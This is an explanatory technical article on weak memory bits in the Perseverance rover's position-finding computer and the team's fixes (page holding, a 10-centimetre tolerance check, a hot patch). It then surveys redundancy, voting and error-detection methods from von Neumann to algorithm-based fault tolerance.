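The team wrote a program to find the damaged cells. It reserves a gigabyte of the base station's memory, fills it with known patterns, reads them back and records the address of anything that has changed.

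The pattern a program writes to memory determines which faults it can detect. Suppose the program writes 11111111 and reads back 11101111. The fourth bit has changed from 1 to 0. If the program had written 00000000, it would have missed the fault, because the faulty cell decays to 0 and would already have held that value.

The program runs the test three times and waits longer each time before reading the data back. A longer wait gives an unreliable cell more chances to fail. With a refresh every 64 milliseconds, a five-second wait covers about 78 refreshes and a 30-second wait about 470.

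The addresses it records are virtual, and the same address can point to different hardware the next time the program runs. To tell whether the same cells were failing again, the engineers had to use further data from the base station to work out the physical address of each error.

The first test took place on 18 June 2025 and found weak bits at 15 physical addresses:

| Run | Wait before reading | Addresses with errors |
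|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 14 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 14 |

The two addresses from the first run appeared in all three runs, and the second and third had 13 addresses in common. Upsets scattered across billions of bits would almost never strike the same place twice, so this repetition is the strongest evidence of lasting damage.

All 15 bits had also failed towards 0. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 32,768. Nash and colleagues describe the memory as one where a stored charge represents 1, so leaking capacitors should turn 1s into 0s and not the reverse.

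The effect of waiting is less clear. The count rose sharply when the wait went from nothing to five seconds, then stayed the same at 30 seconds. But the runs always went from the shortest wait to the longest, so cells in the later runs had also been used more and may have been warmer. In run 1, at least one bit was correct on the first two passes through memory, failed on the third and failed every time afterwards, so a single quick test would have missed it.

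The engineers had expected heat to play a part, because charge leaks faster from a warm cell. But the errors appeared in the June test even though the base station stayed below 60 °C, cooler than it gets during a position calculation. Several position calculations had also gone wrong at lower temperatures. The bits can therefore fail without much heat, but heat may still make a difference, since nobody compared the same cells at different temperatures with everything else unchanged.

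The team repeated the memory test in early July and found 20 weak bits. On 6 July it ran the test immediately after a position calculation and found 27. Many of them were at fixed physical addresses.

The counts of 15, 20 and 27 weak bits probably differ because each test caught a different selection of cells that fail now and then. The tests may also have covered different parts of memory, and the calculation before the third one had probably warmed the chip. Damage building up over those weeks is a less likely explanation. The rover had been on Mars for 1,539 sols when the first test found 15 weak bits, or about one for every 100 sols. At that pace, the 17 sols between the first and third tests should have added none or perhaps one, not 12.

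The test also covered only one gigabyte, less than two-thirds of the chip's 1.55 GiB. Linux and other programs were using some of the rest, so there may well be weak bits that the test could not reach. If weak bits are as common there as in the July test, the whole memory would contain about 40 of them.

Radiation is a plausible cause of the damage, and beam tests on other memory chips have produced the same kind of fault, but the Mars tests show only that the bits are weak, not why. Nash and colleagues describe the mechanism as long-term radiation exposure, though elsewhere they write more cautiously of corruption "potentially caused by aging or radiation effects". They report no memory test from before launch or soon after landing, which would have shown how many of the bits were weak from the start.

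Nash and colleagues also attribute previously unexplained errors in the base station during the Ingenuity mission to weak bits. In their 2024 paper, written before the memory test, Verma and colleagues had traced at least four anomalies in the helicopter's operations to upsets. Neither paper reports whether weak bits caused any of the four. The anomalies may be worth re-examining, since the team had first blamed upsets for the December and January errors too.

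### Keeping programs away from the damaged pages

The team could not repair or replace the chip, but it could stop other programs from using the damaged parts. The engineers wrote a program called memhold that claims the memory pages containing weak bits and holds them while the position calculation runs. This works because Linux will not give a page to one program while another is holding it.

Memhold reads a text file that lists the known bad pages by physical page number, and the team can add to the list as it finds more. A parent process starts the code that holds the pages and reports success while they are held, or an error if anything goes wrong. Memhold also runs the memory test, so it can find new weak bits each time the rover calculates its position.

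An ordinary program cannot ask Linux for a particular physical page. Judging by the settings that Nash and colleagues list, memhold gets around this by requesting a very large amount of memory, originally 940 MiB, finding out which physical pages it has been given and keeping the bad ones. It must then release most of the rest so that the position program has enough memory.

Linux normally uses 4 KiB pages, so holding 29 of them takes 116 KiB, less than 0.01 per cent of the total memory.

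Getting the program to work reliably was harder. On 25 August 2025 the team ran it three times on Mars, and two of the runs failed:

- **Run 1** hit an error after about ten minutes, near the end of the script. The main computer marked the base station as "sick" before it could collect the log files. This is a standard precaution when hardware sends an unexpected signal, and it stops the rover from using that hardware until a command from Earth clears the label.
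- **Run 2** worked perfectly. Memhold held 29 pages, including one that was not on the list and that its own test had just found. The team then ran the memory test three more times and found no errors.
- **Run 3** failed after a minute and a half. Memhold stopped early, so the memory test never ran. The main computer tried to fetch result files that did not exist and marked the base station as sick again.

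The second run is good evidence that the method works. Earlier tests had each found 15 or more weak bits, and three tests in a row now found none. But the evidence covers only one session, and the tests could check only memory that was free at the time.

Nash and colleagues do not say what caused the two failures, but their changes suggest that memhold was overloading the base station. They reduced the memory it requests from 940 to 850 MiB and the number of passes from three to one. They also removed an option that wrote cached data to storage to try to shuffle the memory allocation, and turned on more detailed logging. Three further runs all succeeded.

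These changes probably make the program less thorough. A smaller request is less likely to include every page on the list, and a single pass is more likely to miss a bit that fails only occasionally. One of the weak bits in June showed up only on the third pass. Giving up some thoroughness so that the program would finish seems sensible, because a base station marked as sick can't calculate anything.

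The engineers also turned on a feature that slows the processor as it heats up. If the Snapdragon passes 90 °C, processing stops and the main computer marks the base station as sick. The short 2023 trial stayed far below that temperature, but the full sequence keeps the processor busy much longer. Slowing the processor may also help the weak bits a little by keeping the memory cooler, although Nash and colleagues give only overheating as the reason.

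### Why holding the pages was not enough

New weak bits kept appearing in parts of memory that had tested clean, so two runs on the same pictures still sometimes gave slightly different answers. The original rule rejected those answers.

Some of these bits may have been newly damaged. Others, like many cells in the beam experiments by Söderström and colleagues, had probably been failing intermittently and passed the earlier tests by chance. Either way, a list of bad pages is always somewhat out of date. Testing the memory before every calculation helps, but a cell can pass the test and fail a minute later.

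If the team had kept rejecting every difference and trying again, it might have rejected most attempts, because weak bits, unlike upsets, do not go away between attempts. Each rejection would have left the rover's position uncertain by many metres because the results differed by millimetres.

The engineers instead examined how much the differences affected the results. Nash and colleagues found that a weak bit changed the matching score by a tiny fraction of 1 per cent and typically moved each component of the answer by less than a centimetre. The engineers decided to accept two results that were close enough to each other.

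### The tolerance check

The new check uses the result files from the two runs to compare their reported uncertainties and measure the distance between their positions, both horizontally and in three dimensions. Each of these three comparisons has its own limit, which the team initially set to 10 centimetres. If any comparison exceeds its limit, the calculation counts as failed. Setting a limit to −1 turns that comparison off.

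Suppose the two positions differ by 6 centimetres east-west, 8 north-south and 5 in height. The horizontal distance is √(6² + 8²) = 10 centimetres, which is just within the limit. The three-dimensional distance is √(6² + 8² + 5²) = 11.2 centimetres, so the check rejects the pair.

The three-dimensional distance is never smaller than the horizontal distance. While both limits are 10 centimetres, the horizontal comparison adds nothing, because any pair that fails it also fails the three-dimensional one. The horizontal comparison becomes useful if the team loosens or turns off the three-dimensional limit.

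Comparing the uncertainties is also useful because they determine how far the rover widens its "keep out" zones. If a flipped bit changed the uncertainty from 1.5 to 15 metres in one run, the wider zones might block the rover's path even though both runs agreed on its position. An uncertainty that was too small would be worse, because the rover would leave too little room around hazards.

Like the original comparison, the new check runs on the RAD750. But it was too complex for ordinary spacecraft commands, and a normal update to the main computer's software takes months or years.

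The team used a hot patch, which changes the running software in working memory but not the stored copy. Rankin, Holloway and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of an Arm Kinematics Hot Patch Onboard the Curiosity Rover*, call this the most common way of patching the rover's software.

For Perseverance, the engineers wrote a new function in the C programming language, compiled it on Earth and sent it to the rover. Commands load it into memory and connect it to an existing test command, which then runs it instead of its usual function. The test command reports whether it could read both result files, and a spare memory setting records whether the results were within the limits. The patch doesn't change the stored software, so restarting the main computer should restore the original version, and the rover would have to load the patch again.

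If a run produces no result file, the command has nothing to read and reports a failure, so the rover runs the calculation again. Before this change, one failed transfer could end the whole attempt, as happened in December 2024.

### What the tolerance gains and what it lets through

A ten-centimetre error is small for this program. It is less than half the width of a map cell and less than a third of the algorithm's average difference from human experts, which was 36 centimetres. Rejecting results over a one-millimetre difference had not made the rover's position more accurate in practice.

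| Case | Identical checksums | 10 cm tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| The runs differ by 1 mm | Reject | Accept |
| One run is right and the other is 8 cm off | Reject | Accept |
| One run is right and the other is 5 m off | Reject | Reject |
| Both runs are 5 m off in exactly the same way | Accept | Accept |

The tolerance allows the two runs to differ by at most 10 centimetres. If one of them is free of memory errors, then memory errors have moved the rover's position by no more than that, whichever result it uses.

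There is no such limit if memory errors spoil both runs, because two badly wrong results could land close together and pass. This is very unlikely if the errors are unrelated, so the tolerance adds very little risk from them. The search covers a square 60 metres across. If each wrong result were equally likely to fall anywhere in it, the chance of two landing within 10 centimetres of each other would be about 1 in 115,000.

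A more realistic danger is an error shared by both runs, such as a weak bit that damages the same part of the map each time. The old rule would also have accepted two identical wrong results, but the new rule is somewhat weaker because it also accepts wrong results that differ slightly because of other small errors. Holding the known bad pages makes a shared error less likely, and the main computer's limit on how far a result may move the rover's position should catch the largest errors.

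The tolerance applies only to the final results. The input files still have to match their checksums exactly, because a few wrong bits in a program can do far more damage than a few wrong bits in a picture. For the same reason, a tolerance suits a position, where a small error is nearly harmless, but not compressed files or encryption keys, which must be identical.

Perhaps the biggest loss from the wider tolerance is an early warning of memory faults. The team discovered the weak bits because the original rule treated a one-millimetre difference as a failure. With a 10-centimetre tolerance in January 2025, the check would have passed, and the engineers might have had little reason to test the memory. Damage could then have spread unnoticed for much longer. The memory test that now runs with each calculation partly replaces this warning. Recording the exact difference between the two runs,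 even when the check accepts them, would replace more of it and require almost no extra resources.

On balance, the change looks right for this use. The old rule protected the rover from errors far too small to affect its driving, but risked leaving it with an uncertainty many times larger. The choice of 10 centimetres is harder to assess because Nash and colleagues do not explain it. If the differences are typically below a centimetre, nearly all of the same results might have passed a limit of 2 or 3 centimetres.

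### February 2026

The whole system first succeeded on 2 February 2026, sol 1762 of the mission. Perseverance had driven 159 metres on its own to a relatively featureless area on the rim of Jezero Crater, called "Mala Mala" in JPL's *Perseverance Pinpoints Its Location at Mala Mala*. The rover took five pairs of pictures and sent them to the base station.

The first run failed because one of the pictures did not match its checksum, the same kind of error that had stopped the test in December 2024. This time the rover tried again. The next two runs gave identical answers, and the main computer accepted the result. The processor stayed below 90 °C throughout.

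The new position was 1.27 metres from the old one, and the uncertainty fell from 8.4 metres to 1.5. The correction was less than 1 per cent of the distance driven, so the error in visual odometry was much smaller than the 5 per cent the rover assumes. But the rover cannot measure this error during a drive, so it has to plan for the larger figure.

The smaller uncertainty therefore matters more than the correction. The rover widens each "keep out" zone by the uncertainty. If two zones are 15 metres apart, an uncertainty of 8.4 metres closes the gap, while an uncertainty of 1.5 metres leaves 12 metres open.

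The system worked again on 16 February, after a 36-metre drive directed by human planners. No new memory failures occurred, and the first two runs gave identical answers. The system changed the estimated position by 35 centimetres, which is about the algorithm's average difference from the experts, so it is hard to say whether the new position was more accurate than the old one. The correction on 2 February was larger than any of the algorithm's 264 test errors, so it was probably a real improvement.

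The accepted answers were identical on both days, so they did not test the tolerance, and the original rule would presumably have accepted them too. The 2 February attempt clearly succeeded because the system tried again after a failure. Holding the bad pages may have helped on both days, but there was no comparison run without it. Two successes are also too few to show how often the system will fail.

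NASA announced the achievement on 18 February in an account that is simpler than the engineers' paper and misleading in places. NASA wrote that the team "repeatedly found the rover's position was off by 1 millimeter". The millimetre was the difference between two calculations, and the position itself is known only to within tens of centimetres. Nash and colleagues report a one-millimetre difference for one pair of runs and other minor corruption in later runs.

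Isolating the damaged bits did not solve the problem by itself. New weak bits appeared, and the engineers also had to change what counts as a match by allowing a tolerance between the two results. NASA presents isolation as the solution and mentions neither the new weak bits nor the tolerance, so a reader would conclude that the two results still have to match exactly. NASA's figure of about 25 damaged bits is a fair round number for tests that found 15, 20 and 27, but it makes the damage sound like a fixed set of faults that the team found once and dealt with.

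The two accounts also differ on how established the system was. NASA says the rover first used it "in regular mission operations" on 2 February. Nash and colleagues call the same event a successful demonstration and say they were still working the system into the team's daily planning. The rover did use the new position, so this was more than a shadow-mode trial, but the engineers' wording suggests that the system was not yet routine.

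### Use by late 2026

The original plan was for Perseverance to calculate its position once a sol, after all driving had finished. By October 2026, the newest software allowed the rover "to check its own position against orbital maps mid-drive", according to Mark Maimone, one of the engineers behind the system, in JPL's announcement of the rover's distance record. He gave no figures for how often the rover does this or how often two runs disagree.

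By then, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, and NASA had extended its mission to roughly the end of 2028. The Snapdragon may therefore have to work for two more years without error correction in its memory, and its list of bad pages will probably grow.

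## What repeated runs and voting can guarantee

Perseverance accepts a position when two runs of the same program agree on it. Two runs can still agree on a wrong position, either by coincidence or because one fault affected both. Probability theory shows that a shared fault is usually a much greater danger than coincidence.

### Two runs

Let p be the chance that a single run finishes with a wrong answer and no error signal. If the faults in the two runs are independent, the chance that both answers are wrong is p². The comparison misses the error only if the two wrong answers match. If q is the chance that they match by coincidence, the chance that a wrong answer goes undetected is p²q.

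One fault can also spoil both runs in the same way. Let c be the chance of this common-cause fault. It doesn't shrink when p is squared, because only one thing has to go wrong. Both chances are small, so adding them gives a close approximation:

chance of an undetected error ≈ p²q + c

Suppose p is 0.001, and q and c are both 0.000001. Then p²q is one in a trillion and c is one in a million, so the total is almost exactly one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single run. Nearly all of that total comes from c. Halving c would halve the total, while using a processor with a tenth of the errors would cut p²q a hundredfold but lower the total by only about one part in a million.

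The value of q depends on the kind of answer. Two corrupted positions rarely match because so many wrong positions are possible. A yes-or-no output has only one possible wrong value, so q is 1 and p²q rises to one in a million, as large as c in this example. Comparing intermediate results as well lowers q.

With these numbers, about two pairs of runs in a thousand also disagree, and the comparison doesn't show which run was wrong. The computer then has to try again or do without an answer.

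### Three runs and a vote

With three runs, the computer can take the majority answer. Let R be the chance that one run is right. All three are right with a chance of R³. Exactly two are right with a chance of 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three can be the wrong one. Adding these gives the reliability of triple redundancy:

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

| One run (R) | Majority of three |
|---|---|
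| 0.999 | 0.999997 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |

Voting helps most when individual runs are already reliable. At R = 0.99, it cuts failures from 100 in 10,000 to about 3. At R = 0.5, it makes no difference, and below that it makes results worse because the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single run.

This formula counts every case with two wrong runs as a failure, which is too gloomy if the concern is silent errors. Two wrong answers usually differ from each other, so all three runs disagree and the voter can report a problem. A silent error needs two wrong answers that match. Three runs contain three pairs, so the chance is roughly 3p²q + c, slightly higher than for two runs. For the same p, q and c as before:

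| | Silent error | No agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 in 1,000 | never |
| Two runs | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Three runs | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |

The third run therefore makes the computer much more likely to end up with an answer, but it doesn't make silent errors rarer. Having an answer matters much more for a flight controller than for a parked rover. The third run adds very little computation if the computer starts it only when the first two disagree, because the average at these error rates is then 2.002 runs.

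### When the voter fails

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out much of this theory in lectures in January 1952, which were published in 1956. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and taking the majority result. He assumed that the voter, which he called a "majority organ", could fail too.

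If η is the chance that one machine is wrong and ε the chance that the voter malfunctions, the chance of a wrong output is at most:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the triple-redundancy formula written in terms of errors instead of successes. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the system's error probability is about 0.0013, and the voter accounts for three-quarters of it. If η and ε are both 0.01, it rises to about 0.0103, so three machines and a voter do slightly worse than one machine alone. As von Neumann pointed out, a system like this cannot be more reliable than its last component.

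He also considered a long calculation with a vote after every step. If each voter fails less than one time in six, the error rate of the output can settle slightly above the voter's own. For example, voters that fail 8 per cent of the time give a final error rate of around 10 per cent. If voters fail one time in six or more, the output gradually becomes no better than a coin toss.

Those figures describe the most favourable wiring. Von Neumann's proof for any network required components that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time, and the number of components roughly tripled with each extra step in the longest chain. Ten steps would multiply the hardware by about 59,000. He called this impractical and went on to study a scheme in which a bundle of wires carries each signal.

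Ten years later, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, turned the idea into a design method for computers in space and in military equipment. They mainly considered components that fail permanently and so become less reliable with time. A computer that fails at a constant average rate has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for its mean time to failure. Three such computers with a perfect voter have only a 31 per cent chance of lasting that long, because by then each computer's reliability has fallen below 50 per cent.

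Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore divided the computer into small modules, tripled each one and voted between the copies. Using 60 modules raises reliability from 37 per cent to 95 per cent if the voters are perfect, but reaching 95 per cent takes 67 modules if the voters are 99.9 per cent reliable. They also tripled the voters, so that one failed voter spoils only one of the three signals.

Dividing the machine into more modules helps only up to a point, because each extra module adds voters. The best result in the example was 98.8 per cent, with 1,000 modules, but the voters then take up as much equipment as the tripled modules, making the machine six times its original size. The version with 67 modules is only 3.2 times the original size and seems the better choice.

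All of these results assume that the modules fail independently, so none of them includes c. Independence was a reasonable starting assumption for separate electronic parts that wear out one by one, but it is a much stronger assumption for three runs on the same phone processor.

### Repetition in time, on separate cores and in lockstep

A computer can repeat a calculation on the same processor, as the rover does. This needs no extra hardware but takes twice as long, and the computer can't detect an error until the second run ends. Running both copies at once on separate cores saves that time, but an error in a cache the cores share could affect both copies.

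In lockstep, two or three cores run the same instructions in the same clock cycles, and a circuit compares their outputs. This detects an error within a few cycles, before it can spread through the program. Traditionally, the extra cores could do no other work.

Rogenmoser and Benini, in *From Components to Architecture*, describe a recent design that removes this restriction. Its twelve cores can work independently, in locked pairs or in locked groups of three, and a program can switch between the modes in fewer than 400 clock cycles. At 430 MHz, that is less than a millionth of a second. In a matrix multiplication test, the speeds were:

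| Mode | Million operations per second | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,160 | 100% |
| Pairs | 617 | 53% |
| Threes | 414 | 36% |

The speed falls roughly in proportion to the number of copies, so lockstep still takes about as much computing as ordinary repetition. Its advantage is fast recovery. With three cores, software can restore the faulty one in 363 cycles, and this version adds 1.3 per cent to the area of the twelve-core cluster. Another version restores the core in 24 cycles but adds about 9.4 per cent to the area.

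The voters remain a weak point, as they were for von Neumann. In simulated tests of an earlier chip, the three locked cores handled every injected fault correctly, but the whole chip handled only 99.10 per cent correctly because some parts lay outside the protection. Rogenmoser and Benini address this by making the protected regions overlap. They place the voters in a region where error-correcting codes also check the signals, so a faulty voter produces a code error. This design tolerated more than 99.9 per cent of simulated faults. It took up 2.71 times the area of an unprotected chip, compared with 3.48 times for triplicating everything.

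Lockstep is fast, but it would probably have missed the rover's weak bits. Cores in lockstep normally receive the same data from the same memory. If a memory cell has decayed, every core gets the same wrong pixel and computes the same wrong position, so the voter finds no disagreement. The Swiss and Italian designs deal with this by adding error-correcting memory, which the rover's Snapdragon lacks. Running the computation twice in sequence was slower, but it detected the fault because the damage affected the two runs differently.

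### Permanent faults

A permanent fault in an arithmetic circuit gives the same wrong output every time it receives the same input. Wu and Karri, in *Algorithm Level Re-Computing*, therefore warn that plain repetition can detect only transient faults. The second run has to use the hardware differently to detect a permanent fault.

In *Concurrent Error Detection in ALU's by Recomputing with Shifted Operands*, Patel and Fung (1982) describe a way to detect errors in the arithmetic and logic unit, the part of a processor that adds, subtracts and compares. The unit calculates once with the original numbers and once with their bits shifted to the left. It then shifts the second result back and compares it with the first.

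Take a four-bit adder whose output for the 4s position is stuck at 0:

| Calculation | Correct sum | Faulty output | Shifted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 1 | 0110 (6) | 0010 (2) | not needed |
| 10 + 2 | 1100 (12) | 1000 (8) | 0100 (4) |

Repeating 5 + 1 on the faulty adder would give 2 both times, and the comparison would pass. Shifting each number one binary place to the left doubles it, so the second calculation becomes 10 + 2. The faulty adder gives 8, which becomes 4 when shifted back and does not match the first result of 2. The stuck output lowers both sums by 4, but shifting back halves the second error to 2. With this fault, the results can match only if both are right.

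Real adders also pass carries from one position to the next, so one fault can disturb several bits. Patel and Fung showed that, for most practical designs, their method still detects all errors caused by a fault in the circuitry for one bit position. They assumed that the damage stays within a small area of the chip, but made no assumption about the kind of damage. The method takes about twice the time, and the circuit must be slightly wider to fit the shifted numbers. Wu and Karri give the example of widening a 32-bit circuit to 34 bits.

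Wu and Karri also tried giving each operation to a different circuit the second time, but this can miss a fault. Suppose a chip adds the results of two multiplications, which should be 20 and 30, and one of its multipliers always adds 8 to its answer. The first run gives 28 + 30 = 58. If the multipliers swap jobs, the second gives 20 + 38 = 58, so the totals match and the fault goes undetected. A faulty adder used before the multiplications is easier to detect, because they usually magnify its error by different amounts in the two runs.

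A permanent fault persists, so the computer can find it without repeating every calculation. Wu and Karri let the designer choose to repeat one calculation in every R, which adds 1/R to the running time. Repeating one in ten adds only 10 per cent, but the fault may spoil several results before a check detects it, and most transient errors will go unnoticed.

Memory errors need different remedies. Restarting the rover's computer between runs clears flipped bits in the operating system, which could affect both runs, but it cannot repair weak memory cells or guarantee that the second run uses different memory pages.

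Forcing the second run onto different physical pages would be a stronger method. The position program uses up to half a gigabyte, and the rover's memory test reserved a full gigabyte, so there may be room for two separate sets of pages. The team would have to record the pages used in the first run and block them during the second. This would probably take some work, since memhold sometimes failed when it requested 940 MiB.

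Another option, which nobody appears to have tried on the rover, is to store the second copy of the pictures with every bit inverted. The weak bits on Mars all failed by turning a stored 1 into a 0, so a weak cell that damaged a 1 in the first copy would correctly hold the inverted 0 in the second. The two runs would then differ even if they used the same cells. Wu and Karri mention a related technique for logic circuits, which compares the output for an input with the output for its inverse.

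### Shared software bugs

Repeated runs and voting don't help if the program is wrong. Both runs will make the same mistake, on any hardware, so a bug adds directly to c.

Engineers have tried to solve this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the results are compared. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Like triple redundancy, the method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

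Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared every result with that of a trusted reference program.

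Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For instance, four student programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but it fails when numbers have limited precision, because the cosines of 0.5° and 1° are both 1.000 to three decimal places. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts.

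The students had little professional experience, which limits how far the result applies to industry. However, the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. Changing the language made little difference. According to Shape of Code, the programs in each language, counted separately, had between 424 and 426 joint failures.

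Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one. Results also varied widely between groups, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, but Knight and Leveson, who wrote that specification, say that none of the shared faults they examined in their own experiment came from it. Both may be right about their own programs, since the programmers worked under different conditions. Knight and Leveson's students could ask questions by email, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. The AI systems had only the specification, some examples and a short instruction.

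For the rover, writing a second program would be a lot of work to guard against a small risk. The 264 test panoramas already provide a check for bugs, because human experts located each one by a different method. Comparing results would also be harder, because two separately written programs would rarely agree to the last digit.

### Exact and tolerance checks

An exact comparison works only if healthy runs always give identical results. Rounding can prevent this when the order of addition changes. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000 twice and gets 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1001.

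Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of addition can still affect the result. A program may split a long sum between several threads (parts that run at the same time) and add each partial sum as it arrives. The order can then change from run to run, so the last digits may differ even when nothing is wrong.

The rover's program does not seem to have this problem. Its two runs matched exactly on both days in February 2026, so it can evidently repeat its answer to the last digit when the memory works correctly. This supports the team's view that the earlier differences came from faults. It also means that the tolerance is meant to allow small memory errors, rather than the normal variation between runs that most tolerances are for.

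Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute ran into the rounding problem in an experiment before Knight and Leveson's. Their programs did the same calculation in different orders and seemed to fail when they had not. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. Sharing a function has its own risks, however. In the cosine mistake, the function treated two different angles as equal.

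Repetition does not protect against errors smaller than the check's tolerance, because the check accepts them even when only one run is wrong. The chance of accepting such an error is therefore close to p instead of p²q. The rover's 10-centimetre tolerances are acceptable only because errors that small do no harm.

Widening the limit also makes two badly wrong answers more likely to match. For the rover, raising the limit from 10 centimetres to one metre would increase q from about 1 in 115,000 to about 1 in 1,150, because the area that counts as a match grows with the square of the limit.

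Comparing three runs with a tolerance can give an ambiguous result. If the runs return 0, 8 and 16 centimetres and the tolerance is 10, the middle result agrees with both of the others, but they disagree with each other. For a single number, a simple solution is to take the middle value. If two of the three runs are healthy, the middle value lies between their results or equals one of them, however wrong the third is.

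Two healthy runs can make opposite decisions even when their numbers match within a tolerance, however small. If a program brakes at speeds above 10, a run that calculates 10.01 will brake and one that calculates 9.99 won't. The runs have to agree on a single speed before either one decides whether to brake.

Some systems allow for differences in timing as well as in the size of outputs. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two different programs run on separate, unsynchronized processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay, and backup procedures take over. Detection is enough because the aircraft can fly and land safely without the system.

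### The rover's risk of a wrong position

Verma and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, under their model of errors, the chance of a wrong position due to radiation is "near zero". The formula supports this claim for isolated upsets. At 10 flips a day, an 81-second run has about a 0.0094 chance of containing a flip. If every flip caused a large silent error and the wrong positions were scattered at random over the search area, p²q would be about 1 in 1.3 billion. Even if every run were wrong, the chance would rise only to q, so the disputed upset rate hardly matters to this part of the claim.

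Unlike isolated upsets, weak bits last from one run to the next. If Linux hands out memory at random, we can roughly estimate c. The free gigabyte contains about 262,000 pages. If up to 14 weak bits lie in the first run's data, the chance that the second run puts the same piece of data on one of the pages containing those bits is at most 14 in 262,000, or about 1 in 19,000. That is 70,000 times the figure for isolated upsets. If Linux tends to reuse the same pages after a restart, c could be far higher.

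Most of these shared errors would be as harmless as those the team has already seen. To mislead the rover, a weak bit would have to damage something important in both runs, such as a high digit in the height map, and the wrong position would still have to pass the remaining checks. Holding the known bad pages reduces the risk further. A position error of several metres seems very unlikely, but this depends at least as much on the algorithm's tolerance of bad pixels and on the other checks as on the agreement between two runs.

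Verma and colleagues made their claim before anyone knew about the weak bits. Nash and colleagues repeated it word for word in 2026, under a diagram of the checks, in the paper where they reported the damaged memory. They should have revised it, because it assumes a model that treats radiation errors as separate events, and their own tests had found errors that persist.

The team could check the most doubtful assumption with fairly little effort by recording which physical pages each run used and counting how often the same data landed in the same place. They would learn much less from watching the system work. To show with 95 per cent confidence that c is below one in a million, they would need about three million pairs of runs with no shared errors, and someone would have to verify each position independently. At one pair per Martian day, that would take more than 8,000 years.

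## Checks that cost less than a second run

Running a program twice doubles the time and energy it needs. This is acceptable for Perseverance because it can do other work while it waits for its position, but it may not be for a satellite that analyses pictures all day. Wang and colleagues point out that batteries and solar panels limit the power available to onboard computers, and that space has no air to carry away the computers' heat.

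Some checks take less computation than a second run because they test only certain properties that the programmer knows a correct run has, such as what its numbers should add up to or which steps can follow one another. Each of these checks therefore misses errors that a second run would catch.

### Checksums in matrix arithmetic

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a computer pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. People doing such calculations by hand sometimes used extra sums to catch mistakes. Huang and Abraham adapted this technique for computers in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984).

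Take the matrices [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row.

1. Add up each column of the first matrix and attach the sums, 4 and 6, as an extra row.
2. Add up each row of the second matrix and attach the sums, 11 and 15, as an extra column.
3. Multiply the two enlarged matrices.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
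| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The computer calculated the 41 as 1 × 11 + 2 × 15, without using the 19 or the 22, but the 41 must equal their sum.

Suppose a bit flip turns 22 (010110 in binary) into 54 (110110). Row 1 then adds up to 73 instead of 41, and column 2 adds up to 104 instead of 72. Both are 32 too high, so the wrong number is where row 1 and column 2 cross, and subtracting 32 from it corrects the error.

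Several errors can cancel out. If the four results were 20, 21, 42 and 51, all of them would be wrong, but every row and column would still have the right sum. If only the first three were wrong, row 2 and column 2 would each be 1 too low, and the repair would change the correct 50 to 51. Using the checksums only for detection is therefore safer, and they catch any combination of up to three wrong numbers. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) proposes a code that can repair more errors.

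Whether the checks catch an error also depends on when it happens. Suppose a flip changes the 1 in the first matrix to 5. If this happens before step 1, the computer calculates every checksum from the wrong number and all the checks pass. If it happens between steps 2 and 3, the first row of the result becomes 39 and 46. The row check still passes, because the row checksum is also calculated from the 5, but both column checks fail. Some versions reduce the extra computation by using only one set of sums, and they would miss this error if they used only the row sums. No version would detect the damage if a weak memory bit corrupted a picture before the calculation started.

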